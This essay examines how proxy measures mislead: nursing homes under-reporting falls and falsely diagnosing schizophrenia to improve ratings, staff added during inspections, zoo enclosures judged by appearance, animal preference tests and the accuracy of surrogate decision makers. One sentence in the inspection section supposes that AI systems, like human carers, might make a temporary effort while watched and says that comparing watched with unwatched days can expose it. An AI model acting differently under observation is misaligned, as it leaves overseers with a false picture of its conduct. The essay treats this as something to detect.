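The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) used hospital claims to check what nursing homes had reported. Investigators identified residents on Medicare who had been in hospital because of a fall with a major injury, then looked for the same falls in the homes' assessments. The homes had left out 43% of them, according to *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025). For-profit homes, larger homes and homes belonging to chains failed to report falls most often.

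If every home left out 43% of its falls, the stars would hardly change, because CMS scores homes against each other. But the homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report the falls that investigators found. If two homes each have 100 long-stay residents and five serious falls, and one reports all five while the other reports only one, their published rates will be 5% and 1%. A daughter comparing them for safety would pick the second home. HHS OIG concluded that low published rates probably reflect missing reports more than an absence of falls.

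The residents often can't correct the record. Of those who fell, 63% had cognitive impairments, according to *OIG Reports Examine Trends in Nursing Home Fall Incidents and Underreporting*, a summary of the companion data by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory.

It is harder to say how much of the gap is deliberate. The higher rate of omissions in for-profit homes fits a financial motive, but homes also failed to report falls more often for short-stay residents than for long-stay ones, and the star rating's falls measure covers only long-stay residents. A manager hiding falls purely to protect the rating would have little reason to hide falls by short-stay residents. Careless record-keeping probably explains part of the gap. Home health agencies, which send nurses to people's own homes, have a similar problem. They failed to accurately report 55% of the major-injury falls that appeared in hospital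 claims, according to a 2023 Inspector General figure in slides from a webinar run by the Long Term Care Community Coalition (LTCCC, 2026).

The method also misses falls that didn't lead to a hospital stay, so it can't show how homes report the falls they handle themselves.

The overall star ratings carry some information about falls, even though the falls measure is unreliable. When investigators counted falls from hospital claims, they found higher rates in homes with fewer stars and in homes with fewer nurses, as Arnall Golden Gregory also notes. A family would probably have done better relying on the overall rating than on the published fall rate.

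CMS agreed with the HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) that it should make the falls data complete and accurate. OIG still lists that recommendation as unimplemented, and the next update is due in January 2027.

### Diagnoses that take residents out of the count

A home can also report every fact on the form as its rules require and still mislead, by changing which residents count.

Antipsychotic drugs can sedate people, and some homes have used them to keep residents quiet. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes’ Inappropriate Use of Antipsychotic Drugs Poses a Risk to Residents* notes that regulators have not approved these drugs for dementia and have warned that they may increase the risk of death in people who have it. So CMS measures the share of long-stay residents who receive antipsychotics and includes it in the star ratings.

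The antipsychotic measure leaves out residents with schizophrenia, because antipsychotics are a standard treatment for it and a home shouldn't lose points for treating it. But the exclusion also rewards false diagnoses. If a home has 100 long-stay residents, none with schizophrenia, and 20 take antipsychotics, its rate is 20%. If a doctor wrongly diagnoses 10 of those 20 with schizophrenia, they are no longer counted, and the rate falls to 10 out of 90, or 11%, even though nobody is taking less medication. In the 2023 guide this measure was worth between 15 and 150 points, so a home had more to gain from it than from the falls measure.

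HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026) reviewed 40 completed CMS inspections and found that some homes used schizophrenia diagnoses to mask their misuse of antipsychotics and inflate their ratings. In some cases the home's medical director made the diagnosis to justify the prescription. Some homes also used false diagnoses to get around Medicare safeguards for residents.

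A false diagnosis harms a resident more than a missing fall report does. An unreported fall misleads families who later consider the home, but the resident who fell has already gone to hospital. A false diagnosis of schizophrenia stays on the resident's medical record and can be used to justify giving her more of a drug that may kill her. If anyone tells her family about the diagnosis, they may believe the drug is treating a real illness.

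Forty inspections can show that this happens and how, but not how often. HHS OIG cautions in its companion brief that its examples "do not represent all nursing homes". The national trend can't show how often it happens either. Fortune (2023) reported that the share of counted residents on antipsychotics had dropped below 20%, after the government began tracking it in 2012. Some of that drop may be real and some may come from new diagnoses, but the measure's design makes it impossible to distinguish the two.

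CMS has responded twice. In January 2023 it began auditing schizophrenia diagnoses. A home that fails the audit gets one star for quality measures for six months, which CMS says lowers its overall rating by one star. By the arithmetic above, a home that had been gaining an overall star from its quality measures could lose two. A home that admits the errors before the audit starts may get a lighter penalty.

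In January 2026 CMS began calculating the measure from insurance claims as well as the homes' assessments, and checking the diagnoses that exclude a resident from the measure against those claims. CMS calculated that the national rate would rise from 14.64% to 16.98%. Not all of the difference is due to dishonesty, because the old assessment covered only the previous seven days, so a home could answer truthfully and still miss a prescription.

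The new measure still excludes residents with schizophrenia. In April 2026 CMS corrected it because it had wrongly counted some residents with a history of the illness, according to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases Updated Five-Star Quality Rating Program Technical User’s Guide* (2026). The correction was fair to homes that care for these residents, but claims may be a weaker check on diagnoses than on falls. A hospital emergency team has no reason to invent a broken hip on a nursing home's behalf. But if the home's medical director makes a false diagnosis, it may well also appear on the claims for the resident's treatment, in which case the claims would not expose it.

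HHS OIG also recommended that CMS make sure residents and families know when a home gives antipsychotics. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, which is still open. The idea is inexpensive and probably good, since relatives who know about the drug can at least ask what it is for.

### Extra staff while inspectors are in the building

Inspectors don't have to rely on a home's paperwork because they see the home for themselves, but only for a few days a year. Inspections are supposed to be a surprise, though journalists have reported that homes often know roughly when to expect one. The average gap between inspections is 390 days, and the rules allow no more than 15 months, so a home that hasn't been inspected for a year can reasonably guess that a visit is coming soon.

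Chen and Dillender used daily payroll records from more than 15,000 homes between 2017 and 2019 to study how staffing changes around an inspection. They compared each home with itself rather than with uninspected homes, because homes differ in size, residents and management. They looked at the 100 days before and after the end of each inspection, and measured how staffing in the 30 days on each side differed from staffing further away. They also adjusted for each home's usual pattern by year, month and day of the week, so that a quiet Sunday or a busy January wouldn't be mistaken for a response to inspectors.

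This comparison works if nothing else that affects staffing tends to happen at the same time as an inspection. That seems reasonable, because inspection dates are spread fairly evenly over the year apart from holidays, and the results barely changed when Chen and Dillender removed the inspections from any single week.

Staffing rose during inspections and peaked the day before they ended. On that day the average home had 10.2 more nurse hours than usual (8.0%) and 6.6 more nursing assistant hours (3.4%). Every other main type of staff also worked longer, including therapists, dietitians and social workers. Most of the extra nursing came from regular employees, apparently working additional shifts. The day after the inspection, hours fell to normal or slightly below.

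Homes also had fewer residents to look after. Admissions fell by 9% on the peak day, and temporary discharges, in which a resident leaves and comes back within two weeks, rose by about 4%. Nearly all of the additional discharges were to hospitals. These changes are small in absolute terms. An average home admits 0.79 people a day, so a 9% fall means one fewer admission for every 14 homes. The increase in temporary discharges comes to about one resident for every 100 homes, though a needless hospital trip could still be serious for that resident.

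Vaccinations against flu and pneumonia also increased, and this benefit lasted longer because residents stay vaccinated. Temporary discharges and vaccinations peaked earlier than staffing did, so some homes may have prepared before the inspectors arrived. Chen and Dillender couldn't test this properly because the data on when inspections begin are unreliable.

Some of the additional hours may be needed because inspectors interview staff and ask for records, so other staff have to cover residents' care. But the increase was larger in for-profit homes, in homes with poor past ratings and in areas with more competition, where a better rating is worth more. That pattern is hard to explain by the workload of an inspection alone.

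The extra staff do no harm in themselves, and residents may have a better week, but inspectors judge the home by that week. The payroll data are much harder to improve this way. If a home added the full 16.8 hours of nursing on each of four days, its total for the quarter would rise by only about 0.2%, too little to matter for its staffing stars. A temporary effort affects a continuous record less than it affects the results of a visit, and comparing watched with unwatched days can expose such an effort in other carers, including AI systems.

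### Inspection scores still predict survival

After all this, it would be natural to conclude that the ratings are worthless. Chen and Dillender's own results suggest otherwise.

Chen and Dillender asked whether patients live longer in nursing homes with better inspection scores. Simply comparing death rates wouldn't answer this, because healthier or better-off patients may get into better homes. They used distance instead, since people tend to choose a home near where they live. For each patient, they calculated how much further it was to the nearest home scoring better than its state's median than to the nearest one scoring worse. Patients' predicted risk of death, based on characteristics such as age and existing illnesses, hardly varied with this difference in distance, but their actual death rate was higher where the better home was further away.

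The data covered 5.6 million cases from 2014 to 2019. Going to a home with a better-than-median score predicted a death rate 0.8 percentage points lower over the next 90 days, or about one fewer death for every 125 patients. The difference lasted at least a year. It also held among patients whose stay didn't overlap with the weeks around an inspection, so the temporary improvement in care during those weeks doesn't explain it.

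These inspections apparently detect real differences in care. A badly run home can add shifts for a few days, but it may not be able to train its staff or correct years of poor practice in that time. But gaming seems to make the scores less informative. Among the quarter of homes that increased staffing most during inspections, the link between scores and survival was weaker and no longer statistically significant.

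The scores are also a rough guide to any particular home. They explained 10.3% of the variance in homes' effects on mortality, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32. If both the scores and the effects followed a bell curve, a family that chose the higher-scoring of two randomly selected homes would get the one with the better survival effect about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That improvement matters when a parent's life is at stake, but a good score doesn't prove that a home is better for survival.

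However, Chen and Dillender cite a 2024 study by Olenski and Sacher that found almost no correlation between homes' inspection stars and their effects on survival. The two results may be compatible, because the inspection stars that families see include complaint investigations, while Chen and Dillender used only the scores from regular inspections. A home whose residents have attentive families may attract more complaints than a worse home where nobody visits. If this is why the results differ, CMS could make the stars more useful by publishing the regular inspection score separately. The 0.8-point difference is not an estimate of the benefit of choosing a home with more stars.

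The study also used only each patient's first stay, so its findings apply more to new arrivals than to people who have lived in a home for years. Survival is only part of what residents want. A home could keep people alive while leaving them bored, lonely or stuck in a chair.

Inspections can also produce lasting change, at least when the rule is clear. Chen and Dillender followed homes after inspectors cited them for specific failures. Homes cited for not having a registered nurse on duty for eight hours a day became more than five percentage points more likely to comply, and the improvement lasted at least two years. Homes cited for not having "enough nurses" showed no increase in nurse hours. Citations for unnecessary physical or chemical restraints didn't reduce the use of restraints either. Clear rules may work better because a home knows the next inspector will check the same thing.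 This also fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which effort goes to whatever the observer can measure.

### Preventing falls and letting residents move

Dorothy Twigg's hospital lost money when patients fell but not when they stopped walking. The nursing home rating is better designed in this respect. Under the 2023 guide, a home could earn up to 100 points for having few serious falls among long-stay residents. It could earn up to 150 for limiting declines in residents' ability to move around, and another 150 for limiting increases in the help they needed with daily activities. A home that kept everyone seated might gain 80 points by moving from the worst fifth of homes to the best on falls, but it could lose 135 on movement alone. CMS has since replaced some of the measures because the assessment form changed, so the numbers may differ now.

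However, the home would lose those 135 points only if its staff recorded the decline. The data on both falls and movement come from the home's own assessments, and only falls also leave a record elsewhere. If an unsteady man falls on his way to breakfast and breaks his hip, a hospital will bill Medicare, but there is no such bill if he loses the ability to walk because staff keep telling him to sit down.

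This complicates the Inspector General's recommendation to use hospital claims to correct the falls data. The change would make the ratings more accurate, and CMS should probably adopt it. But it would make falls harder to hide while leaving lost mobility as easy to hide as before. A manager who can no longer leave a fall out of the records has a stronger reason to prevent falls, and the quickest way to do that may be to keep residents in their chairs.

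CMS could reduce this risk by checking residents' movement independently at the same time. For example, an outside therapist could test how well a random sample of residents walk and compare the results with the home's assessments. CMS has already agreed, at HHS OIG's request, to explore whether its improvements to the falls measures could work for other quality measures, and mobility would be a sensible one to start with.

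Even accurate data would not settle how much risk is worth taking. CMS set the weights in its ratings using expert advice on clinical significance and on how much room homes had to improve. One resident might accept a higher chance of a broken hip to walk in the garden every morning, while another might be terrified of falling and prefer to have help. A home that respected both choices could have more falls than one that kept everyone indoors, and would then score worse on the falls measure.

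## Zoo enclosures judged by their appearance

Unlike nursing home inspectors, who can read payroll records and interview residents, a zoo visitor has a few minutes at a fence or a window. She can see how green the enclosure is and whether the animals are active. Her opinion still matters because, as Gading, Schoof and colleagues (2025) note in *Visitor effects on the welfare of captive Sumatran orangutans*, zoos fund their daily operations mainly through visitors.

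### What visitors notice

For *A preliminary assessment of how zoo visitors evaluate animal welfare* (2004), Melfi, McCormick and Gibbs asked 42 visitors to Paignton Zoo in England to rank eight photographs of primate enclosures and eight of tigers doing different things. Every visitor rated the greenest enclosure highly and thought the animals in it would have the best welfare. Most visitors thought that captive and wild tigers behave in much the same way, but they didn't take behaving like a wild tiger as a sign that a captive tiger was doing well.

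Photographs show foliage better than behaviour, so studies that use them may exaggerate how much visitors care about scenery. Salas, Laméris and colleagues (2021), in *Zoo Visitor Attitudes Are More Influenced by Animal Behaviour than Environmental Enrichment*, questioned people who were looking at live animals. They worked at Zoo Planckendael in Belgium, where visitors walk through an outdoor enclosure that houses six ring-tailed lemurs. The researchers built five kinds of enrichment (things that give an animal something to do), including hammocks and bottles that a lemur had to turn by hand until food fell out. Each kind had a natural-looking version made of materials such as wood, rope and burlap, and an artificial-looking version made of plastic or steel, often in bright colours.

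Over ten days the researchers put out three kinds at a time, either all natural-looking or all artificial-looking. Visitors filled in a questionnaire, 174 on natural days and 197 on artificial days, scoring 17 statements such as "The lemurs look happy" from 1 to 7. The two groups' scores didn't differ significantly on any statement.

The lemurs' behaviour mattered more. Visitors who saw lemurs playing or grooming each other thought the animals looked happier and less stressed. They also agreed more strongly that the enclosure resembled the lemurs' natural habitat, although playing and grooming do not change the enclosure. Visitors who saw lemurs resting were more likely to say the animals looked bored.

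Some of these links could be due to chance, because Salas and colleagues compared many behaviours with many statements, and several results only just reached statistical significance. The link between resting and apparent boredom was much clearer (p < 0.001). It could also do the most harm, because a lemur that has eaten well and feels safe may go to sleep in full view, and the zoo would lose approval for it.

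Most earlier studies also found that artificial-looking objects don't put visitors off. Salas and colleagues cite studies of chimpanzees in Chicago and of polar bears that found this. The exception is a study at Brookfield Zoo, near Chicago, in which visitors scoring photographs and videos gave natural-looking enrichment higher marks for welfare. That fits the suspicion that pictures draw attention to scenery. The Brookfield result may also differ because visitors there could compare the two kinds of enrichment, whereas a visitor to Planckendael saw only one.

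### Evidence that visitors judge well

Veasey (2022), in *Differing animal welfare conceptions and what they mean for the future*, found reasons to take zoo visitors' opinions on welfare more seriously, though zoo professionals tend to dismiss them as superficial. He audited a large North American wildlife attraction, where animal care staff scored 133 habitats on five criteria, including suitable company, freedom to behave as the species is motivated to, and how often the animals paced or showed other abnormal behavior. Visitors answered questions about 29 of them by tapping smiling or angry faces on touch screens.

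The habitats where most visitors thought the animals were happy also tended to get high scores from the care staff (correlation 0.63). Visitors also enjoyed those habitats more (correlation 0.55). If other zoos are similar, a manager who wants satisfied customers has a commercial reason to look after the animals.

Visitors were worse at judging health, and their opinion of whether the animals were healthy had practically no correlation with the vets' scores (0.02). The vets had chosen to score habitats on how easily they could give emergency and preventive care there and how often the animals fell ill or died. Their scores had a weak negative correlation with the care staff's (−0.28). One likely reason is that a large, complicated habitat gives an animal more to do but makes the animal harder for a vet to find and treat.

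Veasey wrote the care staff's criteria, trained the staff to use the scale, and then treated their scores as the best available guide to how the animals felt. But those scores are also proxy reports, in which one party describes another's wellbeing. Visitors and staff can both see an animal pacing, and they could share a mistaken idea of what a happy animal looks like. It is reassuring that visitors agreed with people who know the animals well, but the audit included no direct measure of how the animals felt.

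### From visitors' tastes to the zoo's decisions

When Beijing Zoo remodelled a bare mandrill enclosure to look natural and added enrichment, more people visited it and they stayed longer, according to a study that Salas and colleagues describe. The mandrills may well have benefited too. But because the zoo changed the scenery and the enrichment together, a designer can't tell from the larger crowds which of the two to spend money on next time.

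Salas and colleagues report that zoos may also be reluctant to install some enrichment because they assume it will spoil the view for visitors, and that this may be why keepers sometimes provide artificial-looking items only in areas closed to the public. Plastic is often cheaper than natural-looking material, lasts longer and is easier to disinfect. An animal might therefore go without a useful object for most of the day because managers assume visitors would dislike how it looks, although visitors at Planckendael did not dislike such objects.

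Nursing home managers responded to a published formula, but zoo managers have to guess how visitors judge an enclosure, and the animals suffer if the guess is wrong. The problem is unusually easy to fix in zoos, since ten days of simple data collection were enough to test the assumption at one enclosure.

### Making a poor enclosure look natural

A natural look is some evidence that an enclosure suits its animals. In *Do naturalistic enclosures provide suitable environments for zoo animals?*, Fàbregas, Guillén-Salazar and Garcés-Narro (2012) assessed whether 1,381 enclosures in 63 Spanish zoos met the needs of their species. They counted an enclosure as naturalistic if it was designed to copy a recognisable part of the species' habitat. They found 77.8% of the naturalistic enclosures suitable for their animals, compared with 39.7% of the others.

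It is therefore sensible for a visitor to trust green enclosures, but more than a fifth of them don't suit their animals. Judging by greenery would also lead her to condemn many plain enclosures that suit their animals well. Fàbregas and colleagues suggest that inspectors, who have to work quickly, could use a natural design as one sign of suitability.

How well a natural-looking enclosure indicates good care depends on why the zoo built it that way. A designer who studies a forest to find out what a monkey needs may well end up with something that looks like a forest. But it's also possible to create the look alone, by painting a mural on the back wall and planting ferns where the monkey can't reach them.

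Suppose a region has 50 enclosures of each kind, with the Spanish rates of suitability. Its zoos then give every unsuitable plain enclosure a natural look without changing anything that the animals use. (The fractions are averages, since nobody builds 0.15 of an enclosure.)

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Natural-looking enclosures | 50 | 80.15 |
| Suitable ones among them | 38.9 (77.8%) | 38.9 (48.5%) |
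| Plain enclosures | 50 | 19.85 |
| Suitable ones among them | 19.85 (39.7%) | 19.85 (100%) |

The animals live as they did before, and 58.8% of the enclosures are still suitable. A visitor who picked a natural-looking enclosure used to have a 77.8% chance of finding a suitable one. Her chance is now 48.5%, which is lower than if she picked at random, and she would have a better chance with a bare concrete enclosure.

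A natural look stops being a useful sign well before that point. Once the zoos have redecorated about 16 of the 30 unsuitable plain enclosures, natural-looking and plain enclosures are equally likely to be suitable.

Real zoos probably wouldn't reverse the sign, because they would also want to redecorate their suitable plain enclosures. If they redecorated all 50, every enclosure would look natural, and nobody could judge suitability by appearance. The Spanish survey gives no reason to think that zoos there were disguising bad enclosures, but inspectors would give them a reason to start if they awarded marks for a natural look.

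### Zoos without an audience

Visitors may also affect animals just by being there. Researchers found this hard to study because zoos can seldom afford to keep people out. Then the COVID-19 pandemic closed zoos for weeks or months, while keepers continued to feed the animals and clean their enclosures.

Gading and colleagues watched six Sumatran orangutans at Toronto Zoo in 2021, during a lockdown and after visitors returned. The share of observations in which the orangutans were hiding fell by about eight percentage points when visitors came back, although the researchers had expected more hiding and more stress. Stress hormones in the animals' faeces, their digestion and their use of space didn't change significantly. The orangutans scratched themselves or did similar things slightly more often, with one extra bout every 100 minutes.

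The keepers seemed to matter more to the orangutans than the public did. The orangutans' favourite spot, with or without visitors, was a platform near where keepers brought food and enrichment, and they scratched themselves more when keepers came by more often. Gading and colleagues suggest this may reflect frustration, because the orangutans had little control over when the food and the keepers arrived.

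A study of six animals in one zoo can't show how orangutans in general respond to visitors. Five of the six were born in captivity and had always lived around visitors. All six were also observed during the lockdown first, so the researchers couldn't separate the effects of the visitors' return from those of other changes over the summer. In earlier studies, orangutans hid more or had higher stress hormones when crowds were larger, although busy days may also have had more feeding and cleaning.

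Other species reacted quite differently. In *The Impact of COVID-19 Zoo Closures on Behavioural and Physiological Parameters*, Williams, Carter and colleagues (2022) studied apes at Twycross Zoo and baboons at Knowsley Safari, both in England, and reviewed research on other animals. The table combines their own results with those they reviewed.

| Animals | Behaviour with visitors, compared with closure |
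|---|---|
| Bonobos | Less time alone |
| Chimpanzees | More feeding and more use of enrichment |
| Gorillas | Less time alone and less rest |
| Olive baboons | Less sexual and dominance behaviour |
| Meerkats | Less alert, with more friendly contact |
| Red kangaroos | Less active, and used less space |
| Six species of frogs, toads and newts | Less visible |
| Nile crocodiles and flamingos | No clear reaction |

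Williams and colleagues found no significant change in stress hormones in any of the four primates they studied, but they couldn't match faecal samples to individuals, so one distressed animal could have gone unnoticed.

Animals of the same species can also differ. *Behavioral Implications of the Complete Absence of Guests* (Miller, Robinson and Margulis, 2021) compared the behavior of six gorillas at Buffalo Zoo during a closure with their behavior the summer before. The troop as a whole showed no significant change. But the dominant male foraged 67% of the time without visitors, up from 29%, while the other five foraged less. Neither trend was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the contrast is only suggestive.

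Events inside the zoo complicate these comparisons. *Applying Behavioral and Physiological Measures* (Fink, Scarlata and colleagues, 2021) reports on two cheetahs and two giraffes at the Oregon Zoo. The cheetahs spent more time out of sight after the zoo reopened, and the giraffes were more watchful when few people were around. Stress hormones rose in both species between the start of the closure and the reopening. But during that time, vets carried out several procedures on the cheetahs, and keepers introduced a young female to the giraffes.

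A zoo would do better to give each animal somewhere to go out of view, as the new enclosures did for the macaques and tapirs described earlier, and see which animals use it, because on this evidence it can't assume that visitors either distress its animals or entertain them. The closures also left the enclosures unchanged, so even an orangutan who doesn't mind being watched may be living in an enclosure designed for visitors.

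Researchers can disagree about what the same animal behaviour means. In one study, orangutans looked more at visitors who made noise, and the researcher interpreted this as aggression. In another, researchers covered part of the viewing window, and the orangutans tended to face the clear part, which the researchers took as a sign that the animals liked to watch people. Gading and colleagues think both readings could be right, since the orangutans in the second study could choose whether to look and those in the first couldn't get away from the noise. They also suggest that the orangutans in the second study may have liked something else about the area near the clear part of the window.

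### Letting the animal choose

The covered window was a simple preference test, in which researchers infer what an animal wants from what it chooses. Scientists developed such tests largely on farm animals, whose housing had also been judged by its appearance.

In 1965 a British government committee led by the zoologist Rogers Brambell reported on animals in intensive farming. It objected to floors of "chicken wire", a fine hexagonal mesh, in hens' cages because it thought "the bird's foot is not well adapted to grip" the wire, and it recommended a heavy rectangular mesh instead. In 1966 the agriculture minister pointed out in Parliament that the committee had based its housing standards on its own judgement, which science could not yet support (Hansard, 1966).

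*Preference and Motivation Testing* (Fraser and Matthews, 1997) describes a 1973 study in which Hughes and Black kept hens in cages with a different floor in each half and recorded how long the hens spent on each. The hens had no strong preferences, but overall they favoured the fine chicken wire. The wire also broke and left dangerous holes. This was a good reason not to use it, but it had nothing to do with how the floor felt underfoot, and a hen choosing where to stand could hardly take it into account.

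Brambell thought farmers shouldn't wait for experiments. In *Professor Brambell's Address to the Society for Veterinary Ethology* (1967), he said that most people can recognise a contented animal, though only from "a general and uninformed impression of its appearance and behaviour". He compared an animal's suffering to a child's, which a parent acts on without measuring it first. That is a good argument for acting when an animal is plainly in distress, but it is less helpful for choosing between two kinds of wire.

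The way an experimenter sets up a choice can change which option animals prefer. For *Do hens suffer in battery cages?* (1977), the zoologist Marian Dawkins gave hens continuous access to a battery cage and a large pen, and they showed no preference. In another experiment, they chose between a cage and an outdoor run and had to stay for five minutes in the one they picked. They clearly preferred the run, but their past experience strongly influenced the choice. Hens that had lived in cages tended to pick the cage at first, until they had spent a few minutes in the run.

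If Dawkins had stopped after the first trials, she might have concluded that caged hens like cages. A zoo could make the same mistake about an animal that ignores a new pool or climbing frame on the first day, because the animal may only need time to get used to it.

Hens' priorities can also differ from what people expect. In *Welfare and the structure of a battery cage* (1978), Dawkins found that hens preferred a large cage to a small one and grass to wire, but chose a small cage with grass over a larger one with wire. In *The Gordon Memorial Lecture* (2023), Nicol describes a similar experiment in which hens chose a high, flat grid over a low perch. This suggests that they care more about height than about gripping, although people might assume the opposite because hens wrap their feet around perches. Low perches would therefore look right to a visitor but lack the height that hens seem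 to value more.

Hens seem to choose consistently. When Nicol and her colleagues repeatedly offered individual hens a choice between complex environments, the hens typically picked the same one at least five times out of six. A hen that preferred A to B and B to C also usually preferred A to C. In other experiments, hens behaved more calmly and showed less physiological stress in the environments they preferred. These results make it more plausible that a hen's choices reflect something about her welfare.

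### Measuring how much the animal wants it

An animal may do well without the thing it prefers, so researchers also want to know what it will give up to get it. One method is to make the animal work. Fraser and Matthews describe an experiment in which pigs pressed a plate with their noses to get either food or contact with another pig, and the researchers raised the number of presses needed for each reward from one to 30. As the number rose, the pigs pressed enough to keep their food intake fairly constant, but not enough to get as much contact as before.

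Economists would say that the pigs' demand for food was inelastic and their demand for company more elastic. Fraser and Matthews also describe an experiment in which Dawkins deprived hens of food for different lengths of time, then made them choose between a cage with food and a cage with litter, where they could dust-bathe. Under those conditions, the hens seemed to want a dust bath about as much as they wanted food after three hours without it.

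A task that tests what an animal wants has to suit the animal. In one experiment, hens had to peck a key to make their cage bigger. Hens naturally peck for food and walk to reach new places, so a hen that stopped pecking might still have wanted more space but not learned that pecking the key provided it.

Researchers can measure dislike in a similar way. An experimenter trained sheep to walk down a runway to a pen where he restrained them, with or without a pulsed electric current that immobilised them. Over repeated trials, the sheep that received the current became harder to move down the runway than the others, which is strong evidence that they found it worse. Some vets had claimed that the current made procedures such as shearing less distressing, and judging by appearance would have wrongly supported them, because a motionless sheep might look calm.

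Researchers use judgement-bias tests to try to measure an animal's general mood. They might teach a hen that a white card has food behind it and a black card has none, then show her a grey one. If she hurries towards it as if she expects food, they call her response optimistic. The idea comes partly from the finding that people with depression tend to make gloomier judgements.

Nicol reports that this method hasn't worked as simply in hens as researchers hoped. Some hens were consistently optimistic and others consistently pessimistic, largely regardless of whether they lived in an environment they preferred. Living in a less-preferred environment did make a hen's outlook less stable. For now, a single optimistic response to a grey card is poor evidence that a hen has a good home, and the home she chooses is probably a better guide.

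### Where choices mislead

A preference test ranks only the options on offer, so a bear that prefers one concrete den to another may still be badly housed. Beattie points out in *Preference testing of substrates by growing pigs* that such a test can't show whether any of the options is good in absolute terms, and that an animal in a group may just follow its companions.

Preferences also depend on what the animal is doing. Fraser and Matthews explain that pigs like to root in straw, but they avoid lying on it when they are warm and seek it out when they are cold. Sows want it much more just before they give birth. Test results can also depend on the apparatus. Sows chose the narrowest place to give birth in one experiment and the widest in another, perhaps because they could walk straight through the stalls in the first but had to back out of those in the second.

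Other failures come from the limits of an animal's senses and foresight. Many fish swim away from water polluted with copper but stay in water with harmful levels of selenium, presumably because they can't detect the selenium. Hens keep entering a nest box that traps them for hours without food or water. They want to lay an egg and probably don't consider being trapped afterwards.

A strong and repeated choice, from an animal that knows the options, is good evidence of what it wants. It is weaker evidence about the animal's future health, so a keeper who knows that water is poisoned should not let a fish choose it. Duncan's *Science-based assessment of animal welfare* recommends starting with preference tests, then testing how much the choice matters to the animal, and using signs of ill health and stress as supporting evidence.

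Fraser and Matthews quote Duncan's view that many of the alternative farming systems of the 1970s and 1980s owed more to public ideas about welfare than to the animals' needs. Some reformers wanted to move hens back outdoors, although people still remembered losing them to predators, parasites and bad weather. Others tried to give hens every conceivable comfort without knowing which comforts the hens cared about.

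A zoo could apply Duncan's advice to the swings and feeders at Planckendael. Keepers could hang the wooden and plastic versions side by side for a few weeks, count how often the lemurs used each, and then put the favourite behind increasingly heavy doors to see how hard the lemurs would work to reach it. If the lemurs didn't care which they got, the zoo could buy whichever was cheaper and easier to clean, though someone would still have to check the plastic for cracks.

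## When others speak for the dependent

A keeper can find out which feeder a lemur prefers by hanging up both and watching, but a doctor who needs to know whether an unconscious woman would accept a ventilator has to ask someone else, usually her husband or daughter. Their answer is a proxy report, and the doctor may act on it much as if the woman had spoken. Care homes also rely on proxy reports when staff fill in a questionnaire about how happy a resident is.

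A well-meaning proxy can still misrepresent the dependent. He may miss something that doesn't show, such as pain. He may also fill in what he doesn't know with his own values, and report what he would want in her place or what he wants for her. Both errors are hard to catch because the person who could correct him is the one he is speaking for.

### Predicting a relative's treatment choices

Researchers can test how well proxies speak for patients while the patients can still answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 studies that did this. Patients imagined being too ill to decide and said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation. Their proxies, mostly relatives, separately predicted their answers. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma for months, on a ventilator and unlikely to wake,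 and both must say whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops.

The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and stand-ins. The stand-ins were right about the patient's wishes 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss on a yes-or-no question. Stand-ins the patients had picked did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help.

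A later review of dementia scenarios, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a similar median of 71% and a range of 33% to 100%. In two 1990s studies it lists, stand-ins were more accurate if they had discussed the patient's preferences or listened to the patient talk about values. So some conversations may help, even though the pooled results in the 2006 review showed no benefit.

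These percentages can make proxies look more accurate than they are. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 patients said whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and their proxies agreed with them 96% of the time. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who guessed "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. Once the researchers adjusted for how common each answer was, agreement was at best slightly better than chance in all four of the study's scenarios.

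The 2006 reviewers took this idea further in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), where they used surveys of the American public to write a simple rule. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate. It used no information about the individual patient, but on a set of fairly easy scenarios it was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the stand-ins.

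Hospitals shouldn't necessarily replace daughters with a formula. Several studies found that doctors predicted patients' choices even less accurately than stand-ins did, and many patients may care more about who decides than about the decision itself. But there is only weak evidence that a daughter knows what her mother would choose, if that is the reason for asking her.

### Answering with one's own values

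*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* (Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues, 2019) examined where these predictions come from. The researchers recruited 90 pairs of relatives at a hospital in Saudi Arabia. Each person ranked 47 statements about the end of life by priority, then ranked them again as they thought their relative would. The predicted rankings correlated at 0.68 with the predictor's own rankings, but only at 0.42 with the relative's actual rankings. After the researchers removed the part of the second correlation that the predictor's own views could explain, 0.26 remained.

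Using yourself as a guide to your sister is reasonable if the two of you are alike, but these averages imply that relatives' real rankings had a correlation of only about 0.35. People therefore assumed much more agreement than there was, and their predictions were only a little more accurate than their own rankings would have been. The participants were mostly healthy and had an average age of 35, so older couples who have lived through illness together might do better.

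Feeling sure of a partner's wishes is a poor safeguard against getting them wrong. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, asked 667 Swiss adults over 50 how important various things would be to their partner at the end of life, such as not being a burden. More than 80% felt they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. On average, they gave exactly the partner's answer on 5.1 of 11 items, and correctly judged whether an item was important or unimportant to the partner on 8.6. Those who felt surer tended to be more accurate, but not by enough to justify how sure most people were.

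A proxy can also know the patient's wishes and not follow them. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019), 153 people in relationships considered a treatment that might restore a dying patient's health or might leave the patient bedbound or unaware. They decided for themselves, decided for their partner and predicted what their partner would decide. They expected their partner to choose much as they would. But when they decided for their partner, they accepted a chance of recovery about five percentage points lower than they thought their partner would accept. Having discussed the subject made people feel that they knew their partner's wishes, but it didn't make them more likely to follow those wishes.

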